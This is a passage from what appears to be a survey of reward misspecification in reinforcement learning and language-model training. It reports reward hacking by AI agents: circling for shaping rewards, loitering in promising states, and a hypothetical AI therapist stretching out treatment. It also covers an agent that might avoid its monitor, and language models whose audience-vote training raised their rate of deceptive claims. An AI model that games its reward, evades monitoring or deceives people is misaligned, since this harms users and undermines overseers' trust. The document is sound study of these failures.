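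An agent that learns by interaction from the same reversed reward falls over and finds that the episode ends and the losses stop. It then learns to fall over immediately, because a total reward of 0 is better than −50.

Li and colleagues call the offline agent's tendency to stay within the recorded data a survival instinct. They prove that a sufficiently pessimistic agent will perform well even when trained on a wrong reward if every way of staying within the data is good, because the data then guide its behavior in place of the reward. In the hopper tests, they strengthened this effect by deleting the final moments of each fall when they trained on wrong rewards.

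The protection against a wrong reward disappears when the data contain many ways to survive, some of them bad. On logs that mixed the behaviour of several policies, agents with wrong rewards generally did worse than agents with the right one. In another task, which involves a running robot called the half-cheetah, every recording lasts exactly 1,000 steps, so length doesn't distinguish good behaviour from bad. Agents with wrong rewards mostly did no better on this task than the behaviour in the log.

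These experiments come closest to directly testing whether learning from fixed data is safer than learning from interaction, and they suggest that it is, as long as the data are narrow and good. For the claim that interactive agents are sensitive to their rewards, Li and colleagues rely only on theory and earlier evidence. The protection also makes an agent less likely to find good actions outside its data. A pessimistic agent trained on human games of Go, for example, might have been safe from a faulty score, but it would also have been very unlikely to play Move 37.

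### Penalising departures from a reference policy

Developers of language models want some of this protection without giving up interaction. They usually keep a copy of the model from before reinforcement learning, called the reference policy, and charge the new policy for moving away from it. As *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* sets it out, training then maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}), \qquad D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\Big[\ln\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}\Big].$$

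Here $y$ is an output, $r(y)$ is its reward and $\beta$ sets the size of the penalty. The second term, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, is zero if the two policies are identical and grows as the new policy produces more outputs that were rare under the old one. The penalty is used because the reward model was trained on outputs like the old policy's and is expected to be less reliable on other outputs.

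The policy that maximises this expression gives each output the probability $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$, rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1. In the earlier example, where one behaviour in 10,000 triggers the fault, a penalty of $\beta = 1$ holds that behaviour's frequency to about 0.03 percent. At $\beta = 0.1$ the frequency is 69 percent, the same as after ten rounds of unpenalised training, so in this example penalising the agent gives the same result as stopping its training early.

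Gao and colleagues observed much the same thing in language models. Human judgements are expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as a stand-in for people. They trained smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, to predict its preferences, then optimised a language model against the small models. The large model's score rose at first, then fell while the small model's score kept climbing. With a KL penalty, the language model stopped moving away from its starting point sooner, but its score from the large model at each distance was the same. They warn that other training settings might give a different result.

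They used reinforcement learning and also a simpler method, best-of-$n$ sampling, in which the language model writes $n$ answers and the reward model picks one. If $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence, and $a$ and $b$ are constants that depend on the reward model and the method, the true score follows

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(a - b\ln d).$$

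Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-$n$ formula from experiments with up to 1,000 answers, and it then predicted the results for up to 60,000. With $a = 1$ and $b = 0.2$, for example, the true score would peak at 1.25 when the reward model picks from about 1,400 answers, then decline to zero at about 200 billion answers.

Best-of-$n$ sampling picks the highest-scoring of $n$ answers without training the language model. Yet for a given score from the small reward model, the true score was similar under best-of-$n$ sampling and reinforcement learning. The harm therefore comes from selecting strongly for an imperfect score, and learning is one way of doing that. A company that never trained its model on rewards, but published only the highest-scoring answer out of thousands, would have the same problem.

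Larger reward models postponed the decline. More preference data also helped, although Gao and colleagues found no simple formula for its effect, and *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) still treats accurate scaling laws as a goal. The language model's size barely affected how badly it exploited the reward. This fits poorly with Pan and colleagues' finding that larger networks exploit more, but Gao and colleagues tried only two sizes.

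### When the penalty is not enough

In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) relate the effect of penalizing departures from the starting model to the tails of the error in the reward. If the error has light tails, as in a normal distribution, relaxing the penalty can make the best policy arbitrarily useful. If the tails are heavy, some policies earn arbitrarily high reward while being no more useful than the starting model.

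In the earlier example of heavy-tailed error, about one output in a trillion from the reference policy has an error above a million. Suppose a new policy produces such an output once in 1,000 attempts and otherwise behaves as before. Its average reward rises by about 1,000, but its KL divergence is only about $0.001 \times \ln(10^{9}) \approx 0.02$, a tenth of the divergence from picking the better of two answers. The penalty is therefore small, and users see an ordinary model 999 times out of 1,000. This strategy doesn't work with bell-curve errors, because extreme outputs are so rare that the penalty for seeking them out grows much faster than the reward.

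Kwa and colleagues measured the tails of existing reward models and found them consistent with light tails, which is reassuring about current practice. They think future rewards may be heavy-tailed, because heavy tails are common in the real world. Silver and Sutton's list of grounded rewards includes sales, visits and likes, which often vary enormously from one case to the next.

A weak penalty can also fail without unusual statistics. In *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, Deng, Huang and colleagues (2026) used a penalty of $\beta = 0.001$ while training a 3-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems that contained a deliberate loophole. The measured reward reached nearly 0.9 out of 1 within about 50 training steps. The true score, measured on problems without the loophole, peaked at about 0.5, then fell to 0.19 after one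 pass through the training data and to zero after two.

In the same study, Deng and colleagues tested a remedy that relies on a small fixed dataset of clean examples. They first trained the model briefly on these examples and recorded the main directions in which its parameters moved. During reinforcement learning, they let the parameters move only in those directions. The true score then stayed above 0.5 through both passes. They call the result preliminary, and it covers one model and one loophole.

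Training on fixed preference data doesn't by itself stop a model's answers from eventually getting worse. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) examined methods that train a language model directly on people's recorded choices, without a separate reward model or any new data gathered during training. Answers improved and then got worse as the model moved away from its starting point, and Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning fitted the results well. Correcting for answer length, a feature that such models tend to exploit, did not solve the problem.

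### A proxy that cannot be hacked

Skalse et al. (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call a proxy unhackable if raising the expected proxy return can never lower the expected true return. A designer could avoid these problems by choosing such a proxy, even an imperfect one, but the paper proves that almost no proxy is unhackable if the agent can choose any policy, including policies that mix behaviours at random.

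For example, a robot can spend each day collecting cans, mopping or standing idle. Their true values are 2, 1 and 0, and the proxy gives them 3, 1 and 0, so it ranks the three activities correctly. A robot that mops every day earns 1 per day on both measures. If it switches to collecting cans on 40 percent of days and standing idle on the rest, its average proxy reward rises to $0.4 \times 3 = 1.2$ per day and its average true value falls to $0.4 \times 2 = 0.8$.

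The theorem implies that, for any two reward functions, some change in behavior can raise the return under one and lower it under the other, unless one of them is constant and so rewards everything equally. A doubled copy of the true reward is also safe, but that exception is trivial. A return is a weighted sum of how often the agent does each thing, so if two rewards weight those things differently, some change in the mixture will raise one sum and lower the other.

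If the agent can choose from only a finite list of policies, useful unhackable proxies always exist. A robot that had to pick one activity and stick to it could safely use the proxy above. The theorem is therefore a reason to restrict what an agent may do, but restrictions are hardest to write for open-ended environments.

A proxy can fail this standard without leading to disaster, because a single improvement in the proxy that comes with a loss in true reward is enough to fail it. In the example, a robot that maximises the proxy collects cans every day, which is also the best thing it could do. *Correlated Proxies* (2024), which formalises Laidlaw's definition of reward hacking, sets a more practical test. A proxy is hackable only if the policy that maximises it does worse on the true reward than a base policy, such as typical human driving. The robot's proxy passes this test because no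 base policy could do better than collecting cans every day.

### Mistakes that only interaction exposes

Li and colleagues caution that offline learning can go wrong even with the right reward if the fixed dataset is biased. For example, doctors might give a strong drug only to their sickest patients, and the hospital's records might not say how sick each patient was. If patients who took the drug died more often, a program that learned from these records, with survival as its reward, could conclude that the drug kills people. Improving the reward would not correct this mistake, but a trial that gave the drug to randomly chosen patients would soon reveal it.

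Interaction can also expose faults in the reward. The continuing feedback that Leike and colleagues proposed relies on this, and Gao and colleagues calculate how much it could help if developers periodically trained a new reward model on fresh judgements. Splitting the training into $k$ rounds adds $b\,d\ln k$ to the final true score. With $a = 1$, $b = 0.3$ and $d = 10$, the final true score is 3.1 after a single round and 7.9 after five. The calculation assumes that $a$ and $b$ stay the same from round to round, which Gao and colleagues did not test. The extra rounds also do not reduce the ordinary random error that halved the scores in the bell-curve example.

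Learning from interaction can also make a rare fault in the reward easier to find before release. If engineers train a system on a clean log of 100 behaviours, they will probably learn of the fault only after release, when customers have triggered it. An agent that practises a million times in a simulator will trigger it long before then, and the engineers can find it if they check something other than the score. In the boat race, OpenAI's team only had to watch the agent play. They would probably never have learned about the lagoon from a hundred recordings of people playing the game.

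## What sparse and delayed rewards push designers to do

A reward can match the true objective exactly and still be almost useless for training. In chess, an agent rewarded for winning receives zero for dozens of moves and then a single number at the end of the game. This reward is sparse, meaning that it is zero for almost everything the agent does, and delayed, meaning that it arrives long after the actions that earned it. Designers often respond by adding a second reward that arrives sooner and more often. The agent then learns faster, but the combined reward may no longer match what the designers want.

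### Why random behaviour rarely finds the reward

An agent that has never received a reward has no reason to prefer one action to another, so it starts by acting more or less at random. How long it takes to find the reward depends on how far each mistake sets it back. Suppose an agent starts at the closed end of an empty corridor, 20 steps from the goal, and steps forward or back at random. It reaches the goal after about 400 steps on average. If every wrong step instead sends it back to the start, it has to choose correctly 20 times in a row, which takes about two million steps on average. If the goal is 40 steps away, the average is about 1,600 steps without restarts and about two trillion with them.

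Language models don't start from random behaviour, but they have the same problem on long tasks. In a common training method, the model attempts each task several times, and training strengthens the attempts that scored above the group's average. If every attempt scores zero, none is above average and the model learns nothing from the task. A model that succeeds once in 1,000 attempts and gets eight tries at each task learns nothing from about 99 percent of tasks. *Environments as Scaffold* (Yuan, Jin and Cao, 2026) describes agents that get trapped in such zero-reward attempts. Developers can first train the model on expert demonstrations, but these are expensive to collect, and too much imitation makes the agent explore less.

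### Which step earned the score?

Once an agent does score, it has to work out which of its actions deserve the credit, which researchers call the credit assignment problem. In *Hvordan lærer man en computer at køre på cykel?* ("How do you teach a computer to ride a bicycle?"), Randløv (1998) explains it with a simulated bicycle. The agent turns the handlebars a little one way, then the other, then back, and the bicycle falls over. The penalty comes only with the fall, so it is very hard to tell which turns caused the fall and which were helping.

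Working out which choices helped gets harder as a task gets longer, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 choices, and each has an even chance of adding 1 to the final score or subtracting 1. The final score typically varies by about 32 points from run to run, while a single choice changes it by only 2. The agent needs about 4,000 runs before the effect of one choice is twice the size of the random error in its estimate, and even then it will mistake the worse option for the better one in about 23 of the 1,000 choices. With 10 choices per run, it needs only about 40 runs to reach the same ratio of effect to error.

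Besides using a value function, the agent can keep a fading record of recent choices and give the latest ones most of the credit or blame. According to Randløv, the record typically loses half its strength in about 35 steps. That rate seems reasonable for a bicycle, which falls soon after a mistake, but it means a choice made 350 steps before the outcome gets only about a thousandth as much credit as the last one.

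With this method and only a penalty for falling as feedback, the agent fell about 500 times before it learned to balance. Randløv also explains that such sparse feedback is worth the slow learning because the trainer only has to say which situations are good or bad, and doesn't need to know the right action. Gerald Tesauro's backgammon program learned this way over more than a million games against itself. In one opening position it chose a different move from the experts, and a later analysis of the probabilities showed that the program's move was better.

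### The bicycle that rode in circles

In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping* (1998), Randløv and Alstrøm gave an agent the harder task of balancing a bicycle and riding it to a goal. A beginner moving at random will hardly ever reach a distant goal, so they used reward shaping, which means adding intermediate rewards to guide an agent towards a sparse or delayed one.

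In their first experiments, the agent received a reward for riding towards the goal and no penalty for riding away. It learned to ride in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point, earning reward on the half of each circle that approached the goal and receiving no penalty on the other half. In the lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, Klassen (2016) quotes their explanation that the reward function "actually rewarded" this behaviour.

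Course slides from Brown University (2024) describe a robot footballer that should score goals but also earns a reward for getting the ball. The rewards for touching the ball can add up to more than the reward for scoring. The slides suggest balancing the sizes of the two rewards carefully, but describe this as tricky in practice.

### A small bonus that outweighs the goal

The corridor shows why it is tricky. Suppose the goal is 20 steps away and pays 10, after which the episode ends, and $\gamma$ is 0.99. To speed up learning, the designer adds a bonus of 1 for every step towards the goal. An agent that walks straight there collects 20 bonuses and the prize:

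$$(1+\gamma+\cdots+\gamma^{19}) + 10\,\gamma^{19} \approx 18.2 + 8.3 = 26.5$$

An agent that steps forward and back forever earns a bonus on every other step:

$$1+\gamma^2+\gamma^4+\cdots = \frac{1}{1-\gamma^2} \approx 50.3$$

Pacing up and down gives almost twice the return of reaching the goal. The policy with the highest return, about 58.5, is to walk 19 steps and then pace just short of the goal. An observer who saw only those first 19 steps would think the agent was perfectly trained.

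The designer could fix the problem by raising the prize above about 49 or cutting the bonus below about 0.2. But these thresholds depend on the discount factor. At $\gamma = 0.999$, the prize would have to exceed about 499. In an open-ended environment, the designer would also need to know every loop the agent might find and how quickly each one yields reward.

### Paying for progress and charging for retreat

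Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of bonus that never changes which policy is best. The designer gives every state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, called its potential, which can express a guess about how promising the state is. An agent that moves from $s$ to $s'$ then receives the extra reward

$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

The proof is short. Over $T$ steps, the extra rewards add up to

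$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t\big[\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)\big] = \gamma^T\Phi(s_T)-\Phi(s_0).$$

Each step adds a term that the next step subtracts, so only $\gamma^T\Phi(s_T)$ and $-\Phi(s_0)$ remain. If the episode goes on forever and the potential is bounded, $\gamma^T\Phi(s_T)$ shrinks to zero. If the episode ends, the designer can make this term zero by giving the final state a potential of zero. Either way, the total is $-\Phi(s_0)$, which depends only on where the agent started. Every policy therefore gains or loses the same amount, and their ranking stays the same.

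If the potential in the corridor is minus the distance to the goal, it is −20 at the start and 0 at the goal, so every policy gains exactly 20.

| Policy | Return from the goal alone | With 1 per forward step | With the potential-based bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walk straight to the goal | 8.3 | 26.5 | 28.3 |
| Step forward and back at the start | 0 | 50.3 | 20 |
| Walk 19 steps, then pace | 0 | 58.5 | 20 |
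| Stand still | 0 | 0 | 20 |

The first step forward now earns 1.19 and the step back loses 0.80, so the pacing agent still gains a little on each lap. This gives it no advantage over an agent that stands still and earns 0.20 per step, because both add up to 20. Walking to the goal beats them by 8.3, the same margin as before the designer added anything.

Ng and colleagues also showed that any other added reward can make the optimal policy worse at the original task, unless the designer knows more about the environment. This explains the bicycle agent's behavior, since it was rewarded for moving toward the goal but not penalized for moving away.

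Klassen points out that the guarantee also covers policies that are good but not optimal, since the bonus shifts every policy's return by the same amount. The ideal potential would be the true value of each state, because the agent would then have almost nothing left to learn, but designers can only approximate that value. In one test grid in the 1999 paper, moves succeeded about 80 percent of the time, so the potential was minus the distance to the goal divided by 0.8. In another, the agent had to collect numbered flags in order, and the potential rose with each flag. The agent was therefore rewarded only once for each flag, unlike the boat, whose targets reappeared and gave it more reward on every lap.

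Wiewiora shows in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that a learner that receives a potential-based bonus makes the same updates as one that receives no bonus but starts with the potential as its estimate of how good each situation is. The designer's guess therefore acts as a starting estimate that the learner can correct through experience.

### What the theorem leaves out

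The theorem shows that adding a potential-based bonus doesn't change which policies are best under the designer's original reward, so any mistakes in that reward remain. If the boat-race team had added such a bonus to the game score, circling in the lagoon would still have been the best policy, and the agent might have found it sooner.

A potential-based bonus can lengthen training as well as shorten it, according to a University of Queensland textbook. Suppose the corridor is a maze, and the route to the exit begins by leading away from it. A potential based on straight-line distance to the exit then penalizes the agent for those first correct moves. The best policy stays the same, but the agent takes longer to find it.

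How a run ends also matters, because the bonus can reward near misses. If a trainer cuts off every run in the corridor after 20 steps and leaves the potentials as they are, the term $\gamma^T\Phi(s_T)$ no longer vanishes. An agent that is one step short of the goal at the cut-off then keeps about 16 points more than one that never left the start, although neither reached the goal.

Finally, the designer must be able to judge how promising a state is. This is easy for a corridor, but a good potential function for a company, a patient or a half-written proof would require much of the knowledge the agent is supposed to acquire.

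### Rewards for novelty

A designer who doesn't know where the goal is can reward exploration itself. With a curiosity bonus, the agent learns to predict what it will observe next and earns a reward that grows with its prediction error. As places become familiar, the agent learns to predict them and stops earning the bonus there, so it moves on to unfamiliar ones, where it may find the sparse reward.

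Some things never become predictable. Suppose a screen in the corridor shows 0 or 1 at random on every step, and the bonus is the square of the prediction error. The best possible prediction is 0.5, which is wrong by 0.5 every time, so the agent receives a bonus of 0.25 per step however long it watches. At $\gamma = 0.99$, watching forever has a discounted return of 25, compared with 8.3 for walking to the goal. Researchers call this the noisy television problem. Outside simulations, noise is nearly everywhere, including in moving leaves, passing traffic and the agent's own sensors.

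One repair is to reward the agent for reducing its prediction error instead of for the error itself. After the agent has learned that the screen is random, its error stops falling and the screen no longer yields reward. The reward Sutton wants for improving one's understanding of the environment is similar. But an agent can also earn this kind of reward by learning things unrelated to its task, as an assistant could by memorising the telephone directory.

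Designers can also shrink the curiosity bonus to zero during training, so that the original reward determines the agent's final behavior. This works if the agent has found the original reward by then. The theorem of Ng and colleagues does not apply while the bonus is in use, because the bonus depends on what the agent has already seen and not only on its current state.

### Rewarding the means as if it were the end

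Progress bonuses go wrong because the designer rewards something that is good only as a means to something else. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025) study this error in general in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* and find that even a very small amount of it can produce the worst possible behaviour.

Reward measures what is good now, while value also includes what is likely to follow. Marklund and colleagues construct an environment with three states. In the common state, the reward is 0, and an agent that tries to move on reaches the instrumental goal with a small probability $\epsilon$ at each step. Each step in the instrumental goal gives a reward of −1. From there, the agent can stay or move to the terminal goal, which gives a large reward $M$ and returns it to the common state.

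Let $\epsilon = 0.01$ and $M = 100$. An agent that always moves on spends about 100 steps in the common state, then one in each of the others. It earns 99 points in 102 steps, or 0.97 per step, which is the best possible average. Suppose the designer knows that the instrumental goal is an important stage and sets the reward there to 5. An agent that stays there earns 5 per step, while one that moves on averages $105/102 \approx 1.03$. The agent therefore stays, and by the true reward it loses 1 on every step forever, which is the worst result any policy can get.

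A smaller mistake by the designer is enough. The table gives each state's value as its advantage over starting in the common state. An agent at the instrumental goal has saved about 100 steps of waiting, so that state's value is nearly as high as the terminal goal's. The last column shows a proxy reward made of 97 percent reward and 3 percent value.

| State | True reward | Value | Proxy reward |
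|---|---|---|---|
| Common state | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Instrumental goal | −1 | 97.1 | 1.9 |
| Terminal goal | 100 | 99.0 | 100.0 |

Although the proxy looks almost the same as the true reward, an agent that maximises it never leaves the instrumental goal, because under the proxy staying there earns 1.9 per step and moving on averages 1.0. A mixture with just over 2 percent value is enough to cause this. Marklund and colleagues prove that, however small the share of value, the result is equally bad once $M$ is large enough and $\epsilon$ is small enough.

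This happens when the agent can't return often to the high-reward state but can stay as long as it likes in a promising state that gives little reward. Both conditions are common. In medicine, for example, people rarely need to be cured of the same disease twice, but treatment can go on indefinitely.

Potential-based shaping uses the same information safely because it rewards changes in value, and an agent that stays put causes no change. The proxy in the table instead rewards the agent repeatedly for having a high value. Marklund and colleagues cite a related result by Knox and others, who showed that a reward equal to how much each action falls short of the best one also preserves the best policies. But agents they trained on learned approximations of this reward performed poorly, so errors in the estimates still matter.

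### How human choices bring value into the reward

A learned reward can include the value of being close to a goal even if nobody adds it by hand. In the lecture notes *Reward Learning*, Van Roy (2025) gives the example of a robot that should reach treasure in the corner of a grid. A person compares two short clips, one where the robot moves towards the treasure and one where it moves away. It doesn't reach the treasure in either clip, but anyone would prefer the first. Standard methods assume that people choose by the reward earned within the clip, so a reward model can fit this choice only by assigning reward to being near the treasure, whether or not the robot reaches it.

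Marklund and colleagues prove a strong version of this. If people compare single steps from the same state and judge each step by where it is likely to lead, a standard reward model with unlimited data learns the value function instead of the reward. With longer clips, it learns a mixture of the two.

One real example comes from *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game in which the player has to climb past a ladder to fetch a key. An agent trained in 2018 on a reward model learned from human feedback climbed to the top rung and stayed there. It could stand on the rung indefinitely, whereas finishing the level would end the game and stop any further reward. In another game, *Private Eye*, the agent paced left and right below a window where a suspect was hiding.

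Marklund and colleagues give a hypothetical example of a serious application, in which an AI therapist treats people with obsessive-compulsive disorder by asking them to resist a compulsion, such as washing their hands, for a minute at first and then for longer. Its reward model has learned from transcripts by professional therapists, so it rewards each short success. A cured patient leaves and generates no more reward, so the policy that earns the most reward may be to produce one-minute successes indefinitely. The provider would surely notice and fix this, but Marklund and colleagues worry that the system would then settle on another halfway stage that needs another fix.

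These examples don't show how common the failure is. The theorem covers only the three-state environment, and Marklund and colleagues accept that real reward models are unlikely to be exact mixtures of reward and value. They leave a more general theorem to later work. In an earlier paper, Marklund and Van Roy proposed a reward model that scores each clip by the reward within it plus the estimated value of the state where it ends, and learns reward and value separately from people's choices. This addresses the cause directly, but separating reward from value perfectly may be too difficult, and the example shows that a small error is enough to cause the failure.

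### Long tasks for language models

Developers who train language models to write software or use a computer face all of these choices at once. The model may take hundreds of steps and write many thousands of tokens, the short pieces of text it produces one at a time. A test at the end checks whether the task succeeded. In the training methods that Yuan and colleagues use, every token the agent wrote in a run receives the same share of credit, so a pointless search in a successful run gets as much credit per token as a good repair.

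*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* also points out that a score for the outcome alone ignores how the model reached its answer. A lucky guess with an invented argument can score as much as a valid derivation. Developers who want sound reasoning as well as correct answers therefore have a second reason to reward individual steps.

Step-by-step rewards come from a person or a second model that scores each step. If the agent's reward is the sum of these scores, long answers have an advantage. Five steps scored at 0.9 each total 4.5, but 20 padded steps scored at 0.6 each total 12. Developers can also score a step by how likely it is to lead to a correct answer. They estimate this by letting the model finish the solution ten times from that point and counting the successes. This estimate is a value, so an agent that receives it in full at every step has a reason to stay in a promising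 position and put off answering, like the agent on the ladder. Rewarding only the change in the estimate from one step to the next removes that reason, because the intermediate estimates cancel, as in the telescoping sum.

The scorer can still misjudge a step, for instance by scoring it too highly because it sounds confident, and the agent will then learn to sound confident. MONA also scores single steps, but it trains the agent to maximize only the current step's score, so the agent gains nothing by adding unnecessary steps.

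### Hints in place of scores

Cursor, which makes an AI programming tool, has tried to correct individual steps without assigning them rewards. *Composer 2.5*, its announcement of a model released in May 2026, lists "Targeted RL with textual feedback" among the training improvements. According to the trade article *Cursor's Composer 2.5 Brings Smarter, More Reliable AI Coding Agents*, this method addresses the problem that one bad decision in a run of several hundred steps, such as calling a tool that doesn't exist, can be impossible to detect from the final score.

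The blogger pueding, in *Cursor Composer 2.5*, explains the method step by step:

1. The trainer finds a message in the run where the model went wrong.
2. The trainer writes a short hint about what would have been better and inserts it in the text that the model sees at that point.
3. With the hint in view, the model gives different probabilities to its possible next words.
4. Training then moves the probabilities that the model gives without the hint towards those it gives with it, for that message only.

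Meanwhile, ordinary reinforcement learning continues over the whole run. Suppose, for example, that at a certain point the model calls a nonexistent tool 60 percent of the time, but only 2 percent of the time after a reminder of which tools exist. Training brings the 60 percent down towards 2 percent, so that the model no longer needs the reminder.

Hints avoid some of the faults of step-by-step rewards. According to pueding, a hint gives the model an example to match rather than points to collect, so training doesn't reward it for creating more occasions for hints. A hint can also express things a number can't, such as which tool to use. But a hint contains somebody's opinion of what the model should have done. If that opinion is wrong, the model learns the wrong action, even in a run that would have succeeded. Silver and Sutton want to move away from this kind of human prejudgement, which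 hints apply to one message at a time. Hints seem well suited to a missing tool, where nobody disputes the correction, and much less suited to a strange design that might turn out to be brilliant.

Cursor still uses shaped rewards alongside the hints. According to *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*, training also rewarded the model for brief and elegant output. Both are reasonable goals for a programming assistant, but each adds another measure that designers have to weight correctly.

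### Environments that explain more

Yuan and colleagues change what the agent sees instead of changing the reward. They trained two small Qwen3 models on simple science experiments in a text world and on tasks that require calling software functions. During training, the environment added help to its replies about half the time. Early on, the help was a suggested action, such as entering the laboratory when the agent was searching a classroom for equipment. Later, it was a fuller description of the situation, such as a note that part of a circuit still had no power. The agents were tested without this help.

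Across three training algorithms and both models, agents that had received help scored 2.8 percentage points higher on average than agents trained the ordinary way. Scores on the science tasks improved in all six comparisons, by 1.6 to 7 points. These gains are modest, and they are based on each agent's best score during training, which tends to overstate how well both groups perform.

This kind of help may have side effects even though it leaves the reward unchanged. Yuan and colleagues noticed some losses on tasks where the user had left out necessary information or the right function was missing, and the agent should have questioned the request. In one case the score fell from 41 to 34 percent. They suspect that agents accustomed to guidance become too willing to carry on. This is plausible, but their own results support it only weakly. Across all six comparisons, the average score fell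 by less than a point on tasks with missing information and rose by about three points on tasks with missing functions.

### Better credit assignment and the wrong reward

Credit assignment helps an agent learn whatever behavior the reward favors, so improving it doesn't correct the reward. In the corridor with a bonus for every forward step, a perfect learner paces back and forth one step short of the goal forever. A less capable learner that happened to reach the goal early and kept going there would serve its designer better. Credit for individual steps also didn't produce the intended strategy in Çağatan and Zhao's boat race.

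Designers add progress bonuses, curiosity bonuses and scores for single steps largely because agents learn too slowly from the reward the designers really want. An agent that could learn from a rare, late reward would need fewer of these substitutes, and each substitute is a chance to get something wrong. Better credit assignment should therefore reduce misspecification in practice when the late reward is exact, as in chess or formal proof. If the late reward is a poor measure, such as a company's annual profit, better credit assignment removes the errors that the substitutes add but leaves the largest error, which is in the late reward itself.

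Learning from delayed rewards also produces agents that are better at long plans. Byrnes's billion-dollar reward button, for example, would need an agent that can learn from such a delayed reward. A developer who can train an agent on a reward that arrives after a year no longer needs weekly sales figures as a stand-in, but the agent will also know how to work towards something for a year.

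## Whether measurable signals can stand in for goals that are hard to measure

A developer who can wait a year for a result still has to decide what to measure then. The choice is easy in chess because the rules define a win, but good health, fluency in Spanish and honest dealing can only be measured indirectly, through signals that tend to rise and fall with them. Silver and Sutton's list of grounded rewards consists largely of such signals.

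Suppose an assistant earns reward for lowering its user's blood pressure. The reward ignores whether the user still enjoys their meals, because nobody records it. A doctor examines the user's arteries, but only once a year. The assistant can also lower the reading without improving the user's health, by telling them to lie down for an hour before they put on the cuff. More frequent examinations would give earlier information about the arteries, but they wouldn't measure the user's enjoyment of meals or stop the assistant from manipulating the reading. Designers therefore need to know which of these problems they have.

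### Rewards that the agent sees only sometimes

*Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (Parisi, Mohammedalamen and colleagues, 2024) precisely defines a setting in which a reward always exists but only sometimes reaches the agent. A Markov decision process is a loop of states, actions and rewards, and it normally assumes that the agent sees a reward after every action. The paper gives the example of a household robot that gets feedback from its owner and from sensors in the home. If the robot spills water while the owner is out, the floor is still wet even though the robot receives no feedback.

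The framework has two parts. The environment works as before and produces a reward $r^e$ after each action. A second process, the monitor, controls what the agent sees of that reward. The monitor has its own state $s^m$, such as whether the owner is at home. It has its own actions $a^m$, such as asking the owner to look, and its own reward $r^m$, which is often a cost. In place of $r^e$, the agent receives

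$$\hat r^e_t \sim \mathcal{M}(r^e_t, s^m_t, a^m_t),$$

where $\mathcal{M}$ is the rule that the monitor follows. The result can be a number or the symbol $\bot$, which means that the reward is unobservable. The agent's task is still to maximise the discounted sum of $r^e_t + r^m_t$, including the rewards it never sees.

For example, a robot might wash the dishes for 100 evenings. Each evening, the reward is 1 for careful washing and −1 for quick washing, which floods the floor. The robot sees the reward only if it asks the owner to look, and each interruption subtracts 2 from the total. The table compares the true total, without discounting, with the total the robot would calculate if it treated every unseen reward as zero.

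| Strategy | Total if unseen rewards count as zero | True total |
|---|---|---|
| Wash quickly and never ask | 0 | −100 |
| Ask about each method once, then wash carefully without asking | −4 | 94 |
| Try quick washing once, then wash carefully, and ask every evening | −102 | −102 |

A robot that treats missing feedback as a reward of zero never asks for feedback, so it floods the kitchen without learning that this was wrong. The best plan is to accept the penalty for checking the reward twice, then rely on what those checks showed. A company makes the same mistake as the robot when it records every unrated conversation with its chatbot as neutral.

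Unobserved rewards differ from sparse rewards, which are mostly zero but always visible to the agent. They also cause a standard exploration method to fail, in which an agent assumes that anything it hasn't tried is good and then tries it. *Beyond Optimism* (2024) describes a small grid with a large coin, a nearer small coin, and a button that makes the coins' rewards visible. An optimistic agent values both coins equally, so it keeps taking the nearer one. It never learns that the large coin is worth more, because it can't see either coin's reward without first pressing the button, which earns nothing by itself.

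*Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (Kazemipour, Taylor and Bowling, 2025) proves that a suitable algorithm can find the policy with the best worst case even if some rewards never become observable. *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)* (Mohammedalamen and Bowling, 2026) uses neural networks to apply what an agent learns in monitored situations to unmonitored ones. This could let a health assistant learn from yearly examinations how to act during the rest of the year, as long as unexamined months resemble examined ones.

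Parisi and colleagues say that an agent should not conclude that avoiding the monitor or damaging its sensors is a good way to escape criticism. In their framework, rewards count even when the agent can't see them, so it has no reason to draw that conclusion. But an ordinary learning algorithm uses only the rewards it observes, so engineers have to build in some way to estimate the missing ones. Any such estimate needs some basis. For example, if nobody ever checks a salesman's claims, sales figures alone will not show which ones were false.

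### Sales, votes and likes

Silver and Sutton's list includes sales, visits and likes, and El and Zou (2025) tested signals of this kind in *Moloch's Bargain*. They trained two small open language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, to write sales pitches for electronics, campaign statements for political candidates and social media posts about news stories. The model wrote two messages for each product, candidate or story. GPT-4o-mini then played twenty simulated people with different biographies, each of whom chose the message they preferred. Training made the model more likely to write messages like the one the majority chose. The table shows a second version, in which the model also learned to predict the audience's comments.

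El and Zou measured success by contests between the trained and untrained models on 1,024 new items per task. A gain of 5.9 points means the trained model won 55.9 percent of the contests. GPT-4o then compared each message with its source and flagged false or misleading claims.

| Task | Model | Gain in contests (points) | Messages with deceptive claims, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 0.5 | 0.9%, then 1.3% |
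| Sales | Llama | 5.9 | 2.3%, then 2.6% |
| Elections | Qwen | 3.0 | 5.7%, then 7.2% |
| Elections | Llama | 4.9 | 5.1%, then 6.4% |
| Social media | Qwen | 7.5 | 1.7%, then 4.8% |
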